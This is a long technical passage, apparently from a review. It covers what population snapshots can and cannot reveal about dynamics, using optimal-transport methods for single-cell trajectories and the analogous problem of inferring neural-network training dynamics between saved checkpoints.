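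Both methods start from pure random motion, as if every gene fluctuated in the same way. *Cell trajectory inference based on schrödinger problem and a mechanistic model* replaces this with a model of how cells randomly produce RNA and protein.

### From couplings to continuous flows

A coupling links cells at the sampled times but doesn't give their speed or direction between those times. Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier showed that squared-distance transport is equivalent to finding the smooth flow that turns one distribution into the other with the least kinetic energy. Several programs therefore train a neural network to give the velocity at every state and time. TrajectoryNet, from 2020, trains its network by repeatedly simulating cells moving through the flow, which takes a lot of computing.

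*Flow matching* avoids the simulation. The program draws pairs of earlier and later cells from a coupling and connects each pair with a path, usually a straight line. It picks random points on these paths and trains the network to predict the path's velocity at each one. For a pair x<sub>0</sub> and x<sub>1</sub> joined by a straight line over one unit of time, the point at time t is (1 − t)x<sub>0</sub> + t x<sub>1</sub> and the target velocity is x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>0</sub>.

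A flow of this kind assumes that cells in the same state at the same time move in the same direction. It would fail on the crossing cells even if we trained it on the true pairs. The lines from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 1 meet at position 1.5, halfway through the time interval, where one velocity is +3 and the other is −1. The network learns their average, +1. With many cells of each kind, the learned flow carries those that start near 0 to near 1, and those that start near 2 to near 3.

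### Movement in a tissue that doesn't change

In adult blood formation, the mix of cell types stays roughly the same from day to day, although individual cells constantly mature. Because the distributions at two time points match, Waddington-OT would infer that no cell had moved. Zhang, Afanassiev and colleagues introduced StationaryOT, which instead assumes that the tissue is in a steady state and infers movement from where cells appear and disappear.

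Suppose a tissue contains 20 stem cells, 50 intermediate cells and 30 mature cells, in states 0, 1 and 2. In an hour, division adds five stem cells and death removes five mature ones. These changes alone would leave 25, 50 and 25 cells. To restore the original mix with the smallest total squared distance, optimal transport moves five cells from stem to intermediate and five from intermediate to mature, for a total of 10. Moving five stem cells directly to the mature state would give 5 × 2² = 20.

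This gives a direction of development from a single snapshot, but the direction comes from the growth rates. If an analyst wrongly put the births among mature cells and the deaths among stem cells, the inferred direction would reverse. The method also needs the noise level and assumes that cells drift down a landscape. Zhang, Afanassiev and colleagues applied it to the root tips of the plant *Arabidopsis* and found that it could process 110,000 cells in about an hour. *MultistageOT*, a later method for single snapshots, uses a series of transport stages instead of a single step.

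### Millions of cells and more than one kind of data

A full coupling has one entry for every pair of cells, so two samples of 275,000 cells would require about 76 billion entries. In *Mapping cells through time and space with moscot*, Klein, Palla and colleagues (2025) found that Waddington-OT ran out of memory above 75,000 cells per time point. Their program, moscot, recalculates costs when it needs them instead of storing them all. For the largest datasets, it can also restrict the coupling to a simpler, *low-rank* form, which in effect routes cells through a limited number of shared groups. Memory use then grows in proportion to the number of cells.

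Moscot linked 1.7 million cells from mouse embryos across 20 time points, from day 3.5 to day 13.5 of development. It matched known relationships between cell types about as well as TOME, a nearest-neighbour method designed for that dataset. The two methods differed more in their growth rates. Between days 8.0 and 8.25, a version of TOME adapted to single cells implied that over 19% of the embryo's cells were dying, whereas the usual figure after day 7 is below 10%. Moscot's rates were more realistic, but the moscot team could tune them, so they are weak evidence that the couplings are accurate.

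Moscot can also base its costs on several kinds of measurement. In the developing mouse pancreas, Klein and colleagues measured both the RNA in each cell and which stretches of its DNA were open. Using both can separate cells that have similar RNA but different histories, as the second gene did in the crossing example. Their analysis suggested that the protein NEUROD2 regulates one type of hormone-producing cell, and an experiment with human stem cells supported this.

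### Learning growth from the samples

Some newer programs estimate movement and growth together. In Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Simulation-free Unbalanced Dynamic Optimal Transport with General Growth Penalty*, the cost of a flow is

½ ∫∫ (|u|² + Ψ(g)) ρ dx dt,

where ρ is the density of cells, u their velocity and g their growth rate. The penalty Ψ sets the price of growth and death compared with movement. Earlier fast methods required a quadratic penalty, δ²g², which treats growth and death alike. The new program, SUDO, also accepts penalties that favour one over the other.

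The choice of penalty can determine whether cells seem to move at all. In one simulation, two distant clusters start with 1,000 cells each and end with 400 and 2,600. With the quadratic penalty, the program infers that cells died in the first cluster and multiplied in the second, and that none moved between them. With a penalty that forbids net death, it infers that the first cluster grew slightly and that about 700 of its cells moved to the second, multiplying on the way. Both explanations fit the two samples, so the estimated growth rates depend on the penalty the user chooses.

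Ying and colleagues tested both penalties on mouse blood cells that carried inherited DNA barcodes, which reveal how many descendants a cell left and what they became. They didn't use the barcodes for fitting. Cell death is rare in this process, so they expected the growth-only penalty to do better:

| Compared with the barcodes | Quadratic penalty | Growth-only penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlation of growth rates** | 0.43 | 0.64 |
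| **Typical growth error, day 2** | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| **Typical growth error, day 4** | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| **Rank correlation of fates** | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| **Most common fate predicted correctly** | 59% | 64% |

The estimates of growth improved much more than the predictions of fate. More accurate growth rates remove one source of false conversions, but the program still has to infer which cells became which, and it predicted the wrong main fate for more than a third of them.

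### When cells don't take the shortest route

The least-movement assumption is most reasonable when samples are frequent relative to how fast cells change, when they include the intermediate states, and when the measurements distinguish cells that will develop differently. The reprogramming experiment came close to meeting the first two conditions, because the team sampled every half-day and no cells could enter the dish from elsewhere. When they left out a time point, transport between the time points on either side predicted the missing distribution almost as well as a repeat sample would have, though predictions worsened over longer intervals.

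Embryos and adult tissues are harder to analyze. For example, blood cells can move into a tissue between two samples and form a new cluster in the second. Because Waddington-OT has to account for nearly all later cells, it will assign these blood cells ancestors among the cells already in the tissue, probably whichever look most similar. A rapid change can cause the same mistake. If the true precursors pass through a short-lived state between two samples, another cell type may be closer to the final state and appear to be its source.

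Cyclic processes violate the assumption even with perfect sampling. Schiebinger and colleagues acknowledge that optimal transport would miss all the movement in a culture where cells divide out of step, because the mix of cell states stays constant, as it does in adult blood formation.

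## Which dynamics can population snapshots not determine?

Suppose we measure two genes in ten thousand cells, and the cells form a round cloud that thins out equally in every direction. Two more samples, taken a few hours apart, give the same cloud. The cells may only be fluctuating at random, or each cell may also be circling the cloud's centre once a day, with the two genes rising and falling in turn. Rotating a round cloud about its centre doesn't change it, so both kinds of motion produce the same snapshots, and we can't distinguish them by measuring more cells or sampling more often.

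### What the Fokker–Planck equation leaves open

The equation in the first section for the density p of a cloud of cells is called the *Fokker–Planck equation*. In several dimensions, and without division or death, it is

∂p/∂t = −∇·(bp) + ½σ²Δp.

As before, the last term is the diffusion, and ∇·(bp) is the net rate at which the drift b carries cells out of a small region around each point. Suppose we add to b a motion h with ∇·(hp) = 0, which carries as many cells into every small region as out of it. The density still changes in the same way, so the equation determines the drift only up to such an h, called the *circulation*.

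For a round cloud centred on zero, one circulation that snapshots cannot detect is h = ω(−y, x), which turns every cell about the centre at ω radians an hour. Each cell stays at the same distance from the centre, where the density is the same. If a bell-shaped cloud is stretched, with a variance of 4 along x and 1 along y, h = ω(−4y, x) is undetectable instead, because it carries cells around ellipses of equal density. With only one gene, cells lie on a line and cannot circulate, so the problem arises only in two or more dimensions.

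### Entry, noise and hidden variables

*Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots* (Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues, 2018) lists circulation among four things that snapshots leave undetermined. Another is where cells enter and leave the population. Cells enter by division and leave by death, but they can also migrate or cross a boundary the experimenters drew. For example, the paper studied mouse bone marrow cells that carry a surface protein called Kit, and a cell that stops making Kit disappears from such a sample as if it had died. As with StationaryOT, wrong assumptions about entry and exit can reverse the inferred direction, so the paper recommends sorting cells with as few markers as possible.

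Snapshots also don't determine the amount of random motion. A net flow of ten cells an hour from state A to state B could be ten cells going from A to B and none returning, or sixty going and fifty coming back. Similarly, suppose one gene's variance is 1 + t after t hours. Random motion with σ = 1 would produce this, but so would smooth outward motion at speed x/(2(1 + t)) with no randomness. Two cells that start in the same state soon separate under the random motion but stay together under the smooth motion.

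The last unknown is *hidden variables*, lasting properties of a cell that the experiment doesn't measure but that affect what it does next. They might include the packing of its DNA, its proteins or its position in the tissue. Two cells with identical RNA can therefore develop differently, as barcoding experiments have shown in blood.

Weinreb and colleagues built a program, population balance analysis (PBA), with explicit assumptions about these unknowns. It assumes there are no hidden variables or oscillations, and the user supplies the noise level and the rates of entry and exit. In a simulation where cells chose between two fates, PBA's predictions of timing and fate both correlated with the true values at above 0.96. When the supplied rates or noise level were wrong by up to a factor of five, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for timing but fell as low as 0.77 for fate.

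Ignoring oscillations did little harm when they were incidental to the choice of fate. But in a simulated gene network where cells oscillated before escaping to one of two fates, PBA could not predict the fates of the oscillating cells and underestimated how long they oscillated. On real data from 3,803 bone marrow cells, its fate predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with earlier experiments. This figure excludes one group of cells for which PBA disagreed with the original experiment but agreed with more recent ones.

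### When cells only move downhill

PBA rules out circulation by assuming that the drift points straight down a landscape, as in Waddington's picture. The drift is then b = −∇Ψ, where Ψ is the height of the landscape and ∇Ψ is its uphill slope. Suppose the noise level is known and two landscapes produce the same marginals. The difference between their drifts is then a circulation, and it is also the slope ∇φ of some function φ. Cells moving along a nonzero slope ∇φ would climb φ, which would raise their average value of φ. But a circulation doesn't change the distribution, so the average must stay the same. The slope must therefore be zero, and the two drifts the same, wherever there are cells.

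Hashimoto, Gifford and Jaakkola (2016) proved in *Learning Population-Level Diffusions with Generative RNNs* that reversibility is enough to make the dynamics recoverable from population snapshots. A process is reversible if a film of it at equilibrium looks the same played forwards or backwards, so a process with steady circulation is not reversible.

Lavenant and colleagues' guarantee for Global Waddington-OT depends on a similar result about whole paths. Under the assumptions given earlier, the true process is the closest to pure random motion with the same noise level among all random processes that match the marginals at every moment. The landscape may change over time, so cells can signal to one another if each cell responds to the population as a whole.

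A landscape is a strong assumption about how genes interact. Weinreb and colleagues point out that if b = −∇Ψ, the effect of gene 1 on the rate of change of gene 2 must equal the effect of gene 2 on the rate of change of gene 1. Two genes that repress each other equally meet this condition. But no landscape can describe negative feedback in which gene 1 activates gene 2 and gene 2 represses gene 1, because the two effects have opposite signs. Such feedback is common in cells. Weinreb and colleagues call it a paradox that landscapes predict blood cell fates well but imply unrealistic gene regulation.

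### Recovering the noise as well

Biologists rarely know the noise level, and a wrong value distorts the inferred landscape. Suppose the true landscape is flat, and random kicks with σ² = 0.2 are spreading out a cloud of cells whose variance is currently 1. If we assume σ² = 0.5, the cloud is spreading more slowly than our model predicts, so we have to infer an inward pull, which is 0.3 units an hour for a cell 2 units from the centre. If we assume σ² = 0.1, we infer an outward push instead.

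Snapshots of a population at equilibrium can't separate the noise from the drift. *Gradient-Flow SDEs Have Unique Transient Population Dynamics* (Guan, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) compares a population with drift −x and σ² = 1 to one with drift −10x and σ² = 10. Both settle at a variance of ½, because the stronger drift exactly offsets the stronger noise, but the second gets there faster. If both start with a variance of 2, after 0.1 hours the first has a variance of 1.73 and the second 0.70.

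Guan and colleagues proved that, for every fixed landscape with constant noise that is equal in all directions, the marginals over a continuous period determine both the landscape and the noise level unless the population is at equilibrium throughout. They considered two systems with different noise levels that produce the same marginals. Subtracting one system's Fokker–Planck equation from the other's gives a third equation of the same type, and every observed marginal must be an equilibrium of it. This third equation has at most one equilibrium, so the marginals can't have been changing.

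A real time course has only a few samples. Suppose a gene's average stays at zero while its variance is 1, 2 and 3 at three hourly samples. The first two variances fit random motion with σ² = 1, but they also fit a noise-free outward drift proportional to x. The third rules out the drift, which would have doubled the variance again to 4. Guan and colleagues proved a more general result. Given any countable list of landscapes and noise levels, such as all those a computer can store, three different marginals identify the right candidate with probability 1, provided all the candidates start from the same distribution and the sampling times are random.

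Guan and colleagues' theorem shows that, for a fixed landscape with constant noise, drift and noise can sometimes be inferred together from such samples without prior information about either. Maddu, Chardès and Shelley (2024) had stated in *Inferring biological processes with intrinsic noise from cross-sectional data* that prior information about one of them is always needed. Such information remains valuable for noise, because the noise in gene expression often depends on the cell's state. Maddu and colleagues' method is designed for such cases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

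### Why optimal transport always reports zero circulation

Optimal transport does not need to assume that real cells follow a landscape to give an answer without circulation. As Benamou and Brenier showed, its flow is the one with the least kinetic energy. We can split any velocity that fits the marginals into a slope ∇φ and a circulation h, and the energies simply add:

∫ p|∇φ + h|² dx = ∫ p|∇φ|² dx + ∫ p|h|² dx.

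The circulation adds energy without helping to match the marginals, so the cheapest flow has h = 0.

For example, suppose a bell-shaped cloud of cells has a variance of 4 along x and 1 along y on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. If the cloud made a quarter turn, a cell at (2, 0) moved to (0, 2). Optimal transport instead squeezes the cloud along x and stretches it along y, moving that cell to (1, 0). The average squared distance is 10 for the quarter turn and 2 for the squeeze and stretch, so optimal transport gives the squeeze and stretch even if the cloud turned.

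A sample taken halfway through would distinguish these two explanations, because the cloud would be a tilted ellipse if it were turning and round if it were transported. But given the tilted ellipse, the program would find a new flow without circulation for each half of the interval. Nguyen and Malysheva (2026), in *Beyond Gradient Flow*, proved that, under mild conditions, any smooth sequence of marginals can be explained without circulation if the drift can change freely over time. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that circulation is absent, and their simulations with a known rotation support this.

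The same problem affects some related methods. Entropic transport starts from a reference process, usually pure random motion, and adjusts it to fit the samples. Nguyen and Malysheva showed that this adjustment never adds or removes circulation. Any circulation in the result therefore comes from the modeller's choice of reference process, not from the data.

### One rule for clouds of different shapes

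We can learn more if we assume that the drift stays the same throughout the experiment. The rotation (−y, x) has no visible effect on a round cloud, but if the cloud later becomes stretched, the same rotation turns its long axis. The motion (−4y, x) can be invisible in a cloud stretched along x, but it changes the shape of a round one. If the drift is fixed, snapshots of both clouds would therefore reveal either motion.

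Nguyen and Malysheva worked out how many different cloud shapes are needed to rule out circulation when the clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and share a centre. If the cells vary in m independent directions, m shapes are generally enough to rule out every circulation that a polynomial can describe. With three directions, two shapes may not be enough. For example, if one cloud's surfaces of equal density are spheres and the other's are ellipsoids, cells can move along the curves where these surfaces cross without changing either cloud. This motion follows the same equations as a tumbling rigid body.

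Simpler rules need fewer shapes, and a linear drift needs only two. Schiebinger and colleagues sampled their reprogramming data at 39 times and reduced it to 30 coordinates. If all 30 coordinates varied independently, 39 time points would in principle be enough, but samples half a day apart may have very similar shapes. A population that splits into several cell types also doesn't form a single bell-shaped cloud.

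The cloud's shape can't reveal rotation if the cloud stays round. *Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots* (2024) studied linear drift with equal noise in all directions, and found that the drift can be recovered unless the population is at equilibrium or the drift includes a rotation that leaves every marginal unchanged. For example, if all the cells start at zero and spread out at random, the cloud is round at every later time, so snapshots can't show whether it is also rotating.

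If a round cloud moves, the path of its centre can still reveal the rotation. Maddu and colleagues simulated a round cloud spiralling inwards in ten dimensions and gave their program ten snapshots of 8,000 cells. The program recovered the rotation in about four directions, where the centre moved most, but found none in the others, although the simulated cells were rotating there too.

Another advantage of a fixed rule is that the data can rule it out. If one fixed drift fits all the snapshots but no fixed landscape does, the drift must include circulation, provided the rest of the model is right.

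### Two speeds, the same snapshots

Nguyen and Malysheva's count of shapes assumes that we know each marginal's shape and rate of change. An experiment gives only the samples, and motion between them can go unnoticed. This effect, called *aliasing*, can also make a spoked wheel seem to turn slowly in a film.

Suppose the long axis of a stretched cloud turns by either 30° or 210° a day. A stretched cloud looks the same after half a turn, so we only need angles from 0° to 180°:

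| Day | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Angle at 30° a day** | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
| **Angle at 210° a day** | 0° | 105° | 30° | 135° | 60° |

Daily samples are identical whether the cloud rotates at 30° or 210° a day, even if it is also shrinking or spreading, as long as it does so equally in all directions. In general, if the samples are a time Δ apart, adding π/Δ radians per unit of time to the speed leaves every snapshot unchanged. A biologist who sampled once a day could therefore be wrong about the speed by a factor of seven. The direction can be wrong too, since −150° a day also fits.

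Uneven sampling times help distinguish the two speeds. If the third sample came on day 2½ instead of day 2, the angle would be 75° at the slower speed and 165° at the faster one. Much higher speeds could still match all three samples, but a biologist may be able to rule those out because genes can't respond that quickly.

### When the missing information is inside the cell

Hidden variables can make a fixed rule look as if it changes over time. Suppose half of the cells at expression level 5 have accessible DNA near a gene and their expression is rising by 2 units an hour, while expression in the other half is falling by 2 units an hour. The average drift at level 5 is zero. If three quarters of the cells there have accessible DNA the next day, the average becomes +1, although neither kind of cell has changed its behaviour. With a fixed noise level, marginals can at best determine this average,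 as Mareček and colleagues note. Measuring DNA accessibility as well could restore a fixed rule, but it adds dimensions, so ruling out circulation would take more shapes.

Snapshots may not determine the properties of a hidden process even when it affects the measurements. Suppose a drug briefly raises the amount of an unmeasured protein by 1 unit. Each hour the protein keeps a fraction r of its level, while the RNA keeps a fraction s of its own level and gains an amount equal to the protein's level at the start of the hour. If r = 0.2 and s = 0.4, the average RNA at hourly intervals is 0, 1, 0.6 and 0.28. If r = 0.4 and s = 0.2, the averages are the same. Mareček and colleagues proved that swapping the two fractions never changes the averages, whatever the input. We would need prior knowledge or information from the spread of cells within each snapshot to find out whether the protein or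 the RNA lasts longer.

Snapshots can disprove a fixed rule for the measured variables, which sometimes shows that something is missing, but they can't confirm that the measurements include everything that matters. Nguyen and Malysheva simulated two rotating variables and kept only one of them. While the distribution was still settling, the changes in that variable's variance didn't fit any fixed linear rule for one variable. When they kept both variables and started the system at equilibrium, a model with no rotation fitted every snapshot perfectly.

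### When does this limit reach networks?

None of these studies tests its results on training checkpoints, so applying them to networks is an argument by analogy. However, Nguyen and Malysheva, citing Kunin and colleagues (2024), list stochastic optimization, the kind of noisy search used to train networks, among the processes where circulation drives the dynamics.

Checkpoints from a single training run can reveal circulation because they follow the same network over time. If two of the network's weights move in a circle, successive checkpoints show them at different points on it. Aliasing can still hide this motion if the weights complete a whole turn between checkpoints, but a researcher with the code and data can rerun that stretch and save checkpoints more often.

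The limit applies again when researchers pool runs and don't record which run each score came from. Suppose someone trains ten models from different seeds and tests them on grammar and arithmetic. At step 1,000, five are good at grammar and five at arithmetic, and the same is true at step 2,000. Each model may have kept its strength, or all ten may have switched. The pooled scores would look the same either way. Researchers who want to treat runs as a population can still tell these cases apart by labeling each score with its run.

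Features are harder to follow between checkpoints because they may have no lasting labels. Suppose a researcher fits a new autoencoder at each of two checkpoints and each time finds 300 features for computer code and 700 for prose. The totals would be the same whether no feature changed or all 300 code features became prose features and 300 prose features became code features. Features can also appear and disappear, just as cells enter and leave a population. Matching each feature to the most similar one at the next checkpoint assumes as little change as possible, much as optimal transport does, so it can miss features that exchanged roles.

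When researchers reduce a checkpoint to a few scores, the weights and the optimizer state become hidden variables. Unlike biologists, they can go back and examine the weights, and the optimizer state if someone saved it.

The theorems that assume a fixed rule also fit training poorly, because most runs change the learning rate. The simplest training method multiplies the gradient from each batch by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights. If η falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the drift per step shrinks tenfold, but the variance of the noise per step shrinks a hundredfold. No rescaling of time can keep both constant. Measuring time by the sum of the learning rates, as in gradient flow time, keeps the drift per unit of time constant, but the noise variance per unit of time still falls tenfold.

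Guan and colleagues' result can fail if the rule changes over time. The gene whose variance was 1, 2 and 3 would have the same variances if σ² were 2 instead of 1 and there were also an inward pull of x/(2(1 + t)), which weakens over time. Both explanations fit at every moment, even though the population is never at equilibrium. Someone who knew only the pooled distribution of many runs, and not the schedule, would face the same ambiguity.

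A change in the training data can alter the direction of the drift as well as its size. If a run switches from mostly web text to mostly code at step 100,000, the same weights will start moving in a different direction, and redefining the time variable cannot correct for that. Fitting one fixed rule to checkpoints from before and after the switch would therefore be a mistake. Guan and colleagues give conditions under which the dynamics remain identifiable when the rule changes at distinct times. Those times are often unknown for cells but are logged in a well-documented training run.

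## What can be known of training between saved checkpoints?

Researchers can calculate the gradient at a checkpoint exactly, and in the simplest kind of training it gives the direction of the next step. But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the direction of the first step can be a poor guide to where the network will be at the next checkpoint.

### One step and two steps

Suppose a network has a single weight, x, and its loss is L = ½ × 10 × x². The 10 is the *curvature*, or how fast the slope changes with x. The gradient is 10x, and each training step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, here 0.19. From x = 1, the first step is −1.9, which takes the weight past the minimum at 0 to −0.9. The second step is +1.71, so the net change over two steps is only −0.19.

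| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | −0.9 | 0.81 | −0.73 | 0.66 |
| **Loss** | 5 | 4.05 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 2.15 |

If we save every second step, x seems to fall steadily because aliasing hides the swings. Doubling the change from the first step predicts a change of −3.8 over two steps, which is twenty times too large. Assuming that x decreases smoothly predicts a value of 0.02 after two steps, but the actual value is 0.81.

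The direction of the change between checkpoints can also mislead. Suppose a second weight, y, also starts at 1 but has a curvature of 0.1. Its first step is −0.019, a hundredth of the first step in x, but after 100 steps x has changed by −1.00 and y by −0.85.

Momentum also complicates inference, because many optimizers update weights using a decaying sum of past gradients. Suppose each step multiplies this sum by 0.9 and adds the new gradient. If a weight's gradient has long been 1, the sum is 10. If the gradient then switches to −1, the sum becomes 8, then 6.2, and the weight keeps moving in its old direction for six steps. Without the saved optimizer state, a prediction based on the current gradient would get the direction wrong for all six.

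The learning-rate schedule changes the size of the steps, but researchers can look it up if the run is well documented. Batch noise is harder to allow for. If the average gradient moves a weight by 1 unit a step and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units, a single step mostly reflects noise. Over 1,000 steps, the average gradient moves the weight by 1,000 units, while the standard deviation of the noise grows to only about 316. Noise can also make neighbouring checkpoints differ. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared checkpoints of a model from the Allen Institute for AI and found that their internal structures differed while the learning rate was high and converged as it fell to zero. Shrinking noise would explain this, although the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

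### Training at the edge of stability

In the one-weight example, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.19 × 10 = −0.9. If the curvature were 11, the factor would be −1.09, and the swings would grow by 9% a step. The swings grow when the curvature is above 2 divided by the step size, or about 10.5.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that successful training usually reaches this threshold. They used the whole dataset in every batch, which removes batch noise, and measured the *sharpness*, the curvature in the steepest direction. The sharpness rose to the threshold and then hovered there. In one network with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Training recovered, and the loss kept falling over longer periods. A smaller step size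 can prevent the swings, but one such run took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

The swings also affect the average path. Suppose L = ½Sx², where the curvature S is itself a weight. At x = 0, the gradient for S is zero. At x = 0.2 or x = −0.2 it is 0.02, so a swing to either side pushes S down. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this effect to derive an equation for the average position w:

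dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

Here η is the step size, S is the sharpness, and σ² is the variance of the swings. While training is at the threshold, σ² takes the value that keeps the sharpness from rising further. In an image classifier, this *central flow* stayed close to the real path, while a smooth descent of the loss moved steadily away from it.

In principle, we can use central flow to predict the average path from a single checkpoint. *Edge Flow* (2026) also tracks the size of the swings and reproduces how the sharpness initially overshoots the threshold. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends a related approach to optimizers with momentum. But central flow assumes that every batch contains the whole dataset, and in 2024 Cohen, Damian and colleagues called an equivalent for random batches an open question.

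### States and detours

Other methods search the saved checkpoints for points where a run enters a different phase. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, used a *hidden Markov model*, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates the probability of moving from any state to any other. They trained networks from 40 random seeds per task and summarised each checkpoint with 14 measures of its weights, such as their average size.

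One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Some training runs needed thousands more passes through the data than others to learn this. The fast runs went straight from state 1 to state 3, while slower ones went through state 2, or through states 5 and 2. Hu and colleagues call a state a *detour* if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to learn more slowly. The share of checkpoints in each state explained 98% of the variation in learning time.

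The shares come from complete runs, so this figure is not a forecast. A run that learns late also tends to spend more time in the states before learning. The team's changes to training are better evidence. When they removed two stabilising components from an image classifier, its single path split into a fast path and a slow one. When they stabilised training on the addition task, the detours disappeared and learning became about 30 times faster.

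*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied the same 14 measures to language models and divided their training into five states. In either study, a state that a run entered and left between two checkpoints would be missing from the map.

### Splitting the loss by direction

POLCA, the method behind *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, estimates how much movement in each direction changed the loss on each example. For a direction b, its estimate is

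(g·b)(Δ·b) + ½λ(Δ·b)²,

where g is the example's gradient at the first checkpoint, Δ is the change in the weights by the next one, and λ is the curvature along b. In the one-weight example, with checkpoints two steps apart, this gives 10 × (−0.19) + ½ × 10 × 0.19² = −1.72, which is the true change in loss. The formula is exact there because the loss is a parabola. In a real network it is an approximation, and a longer gap between checkpoints generally makes it less reliable.

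The team tested POLCA on a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They measured the loss every 20 steps (a table of settings lists 5) and chose 50 directions of high curvature. When they grouped output digits by ordinary loss curves, digits that needed a carry made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, such digits made up 97% of one group.

They also counted groups that had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the total loss had flattened. They found none using ordinary loss curves and 36% using POLCA. But they defined a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, however gentle the acceleration. The count also depends on the directions used. Random directions still gave a group with 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had late breakthroughs. The team expects a weaker signal in larger models, for which frequent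 checkpoints may take too many resources.

### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near a checkpoint. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's, then V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup> as ε shrinks. For a single weight x at a checkpoint where x = 0, if the loss is x², the values within ε run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is x⁴, λ is ¼. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. Researchers estimate λ for a real network by taking many small random steps around the checkpoint, with a pull back towards it, and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

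In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with 3 million weights. They used plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for changes in the model that coincided with those stages. In the first stage the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, and in the second it learned common longer sequences. The two parts of its induction mechanism formed in the third and fourth stages. Other random seeds gave similar divisions. The boundaries depend partly on the choice of time axis, because the team looked for points where the curve was nearly flat against the logarithm of training time.

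For most detected transitions, researchers found the boundary first and then an event to explain it. POLCA, for example, labelled its groups of words after forming them. A boundary and an event can match by chance. If a researcher tracks twenty measures that each change rapidly once, at a random time, five equal stages will contain four changes each on average.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first disabled parts of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model to find which ones it uses to match brackets. They then tried to estimate how the loss changes around each of the model's 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, by taking random steps from the saved weights. With the usual settings, these steps moved weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimates no longer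 described the checkpoint's surroundings. A stronger pull back toward the saved weights kept the predictions intact, but the estimates then reflected little except the pull.

Ji and colleagues therefore used only weight settings that preserved the predictions. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the total curvature around a component had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect on bracket matching. Much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so the curvature is better evidence of when the model was changing than of which component was responsible.

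### Straight lines between checkpoints

*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) attributes changes in a network's outputs to *modes*, patterns in which many weights move together. The method extracts the modes from the weight changes between successive checkpoints, then adds up each mode's effect on the outputs along the *chord*, the straight line from one checkpoint's weights to the next.

The total is correct whatever route training took, because it depends only on the two end points, but the division among modes can be wrong. Suppose the output is xy and both weights go from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between the checkpoints, each weight contributes ½. If training instead moved x first and then y, x contributed nothing, because y was still zero, and y contributed the whole change.

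Honarvar applied the method to 51 public checkpoints of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, which gave 50 modes. On 128 new passages, the 20 modes with the largest effects reproduced 97% of the variation in how the next-token scores had changed since the start of training. Yet the token with the highest reconstructed score was never the trained model's top token, because small errors among 50,304 scores can change which is highest. Large movements didn't always have large effects. The five modes with the largest effects reproduced 73% of the variation, while the five with the most movement reproduced 13%.

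The modes depend on how often the run was saved. With 101 checkpoints instead of 51, the number of modes needed to account for 90% of their combined squared effects rose from 13 to 21. In a much smaller transformer, saving every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 raised this number only from 2 to 3 on average. But the top five modes at the two spacings overlapped by only 0.53, where 1 means they cover the same directions. The finding that a few modes dominate is therefore more secure than the identity of any one mode.

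Honarvar also retrained small transformers while blocking all movement along the top mode from an earlier run. After 7,000 steps, accuracy on new examples was 30%, compared with 96% in normal training. Blocking a mode with similar movement but less effect on the outputs left accuracy at 89%. This is good evidence that the top mode mattered for learning the task, at least within the 10,000 steps of the experiment. The method needs the earlier run's complete record, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have identified the mode in advance.

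### What sparse saving hides

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a sharp drop in one measure of a model's internal processing between steps 256 and 512. With no checkpoint in between, the drop could have taken anywhere from one step to all 256. If another measure changed in the same gap, we couldn't tell which changed first, so we couldn't rule out either as a cause of the other. Sometimes the first checkpoint comes too late to show when a pattern appeared. The first public checkpoint of the language model Apertus comes after 210 billion tokens, and *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) found that the pattern it tracked was already there.

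A structure that forms and disappears between saved checkpoints may leave no direct trace in them. Suppose an attention head starts copying earlier words at step 3,200 and stops at step 3,700. Checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 4,000 would not show the copying, even if a later mechanism could not have formed without it.

A chord, the straight line between two saved checkpoints, leaves out any detours the weights took between them. If a weight goes from 0 to 3 and back to 1, it travels 5 units, but the chord is only 1 unit long. With many weights, the chord can also pass through settings that the run never visited, where the network may behave quite differently.

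### Replaying the missing steps

Unlike biologists, researchers who study neural networks can go back and record what they missed. They replay the run from the last checkpoint before the gap, with the same batches in the same order, and save every step. For Pythia, replaying steps 3,000 to 4,000 takes about 0.7% of the full run's computation. With enough computing power, researchers can also repeat the whole run from the beginning, as *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) did with different save intervals.

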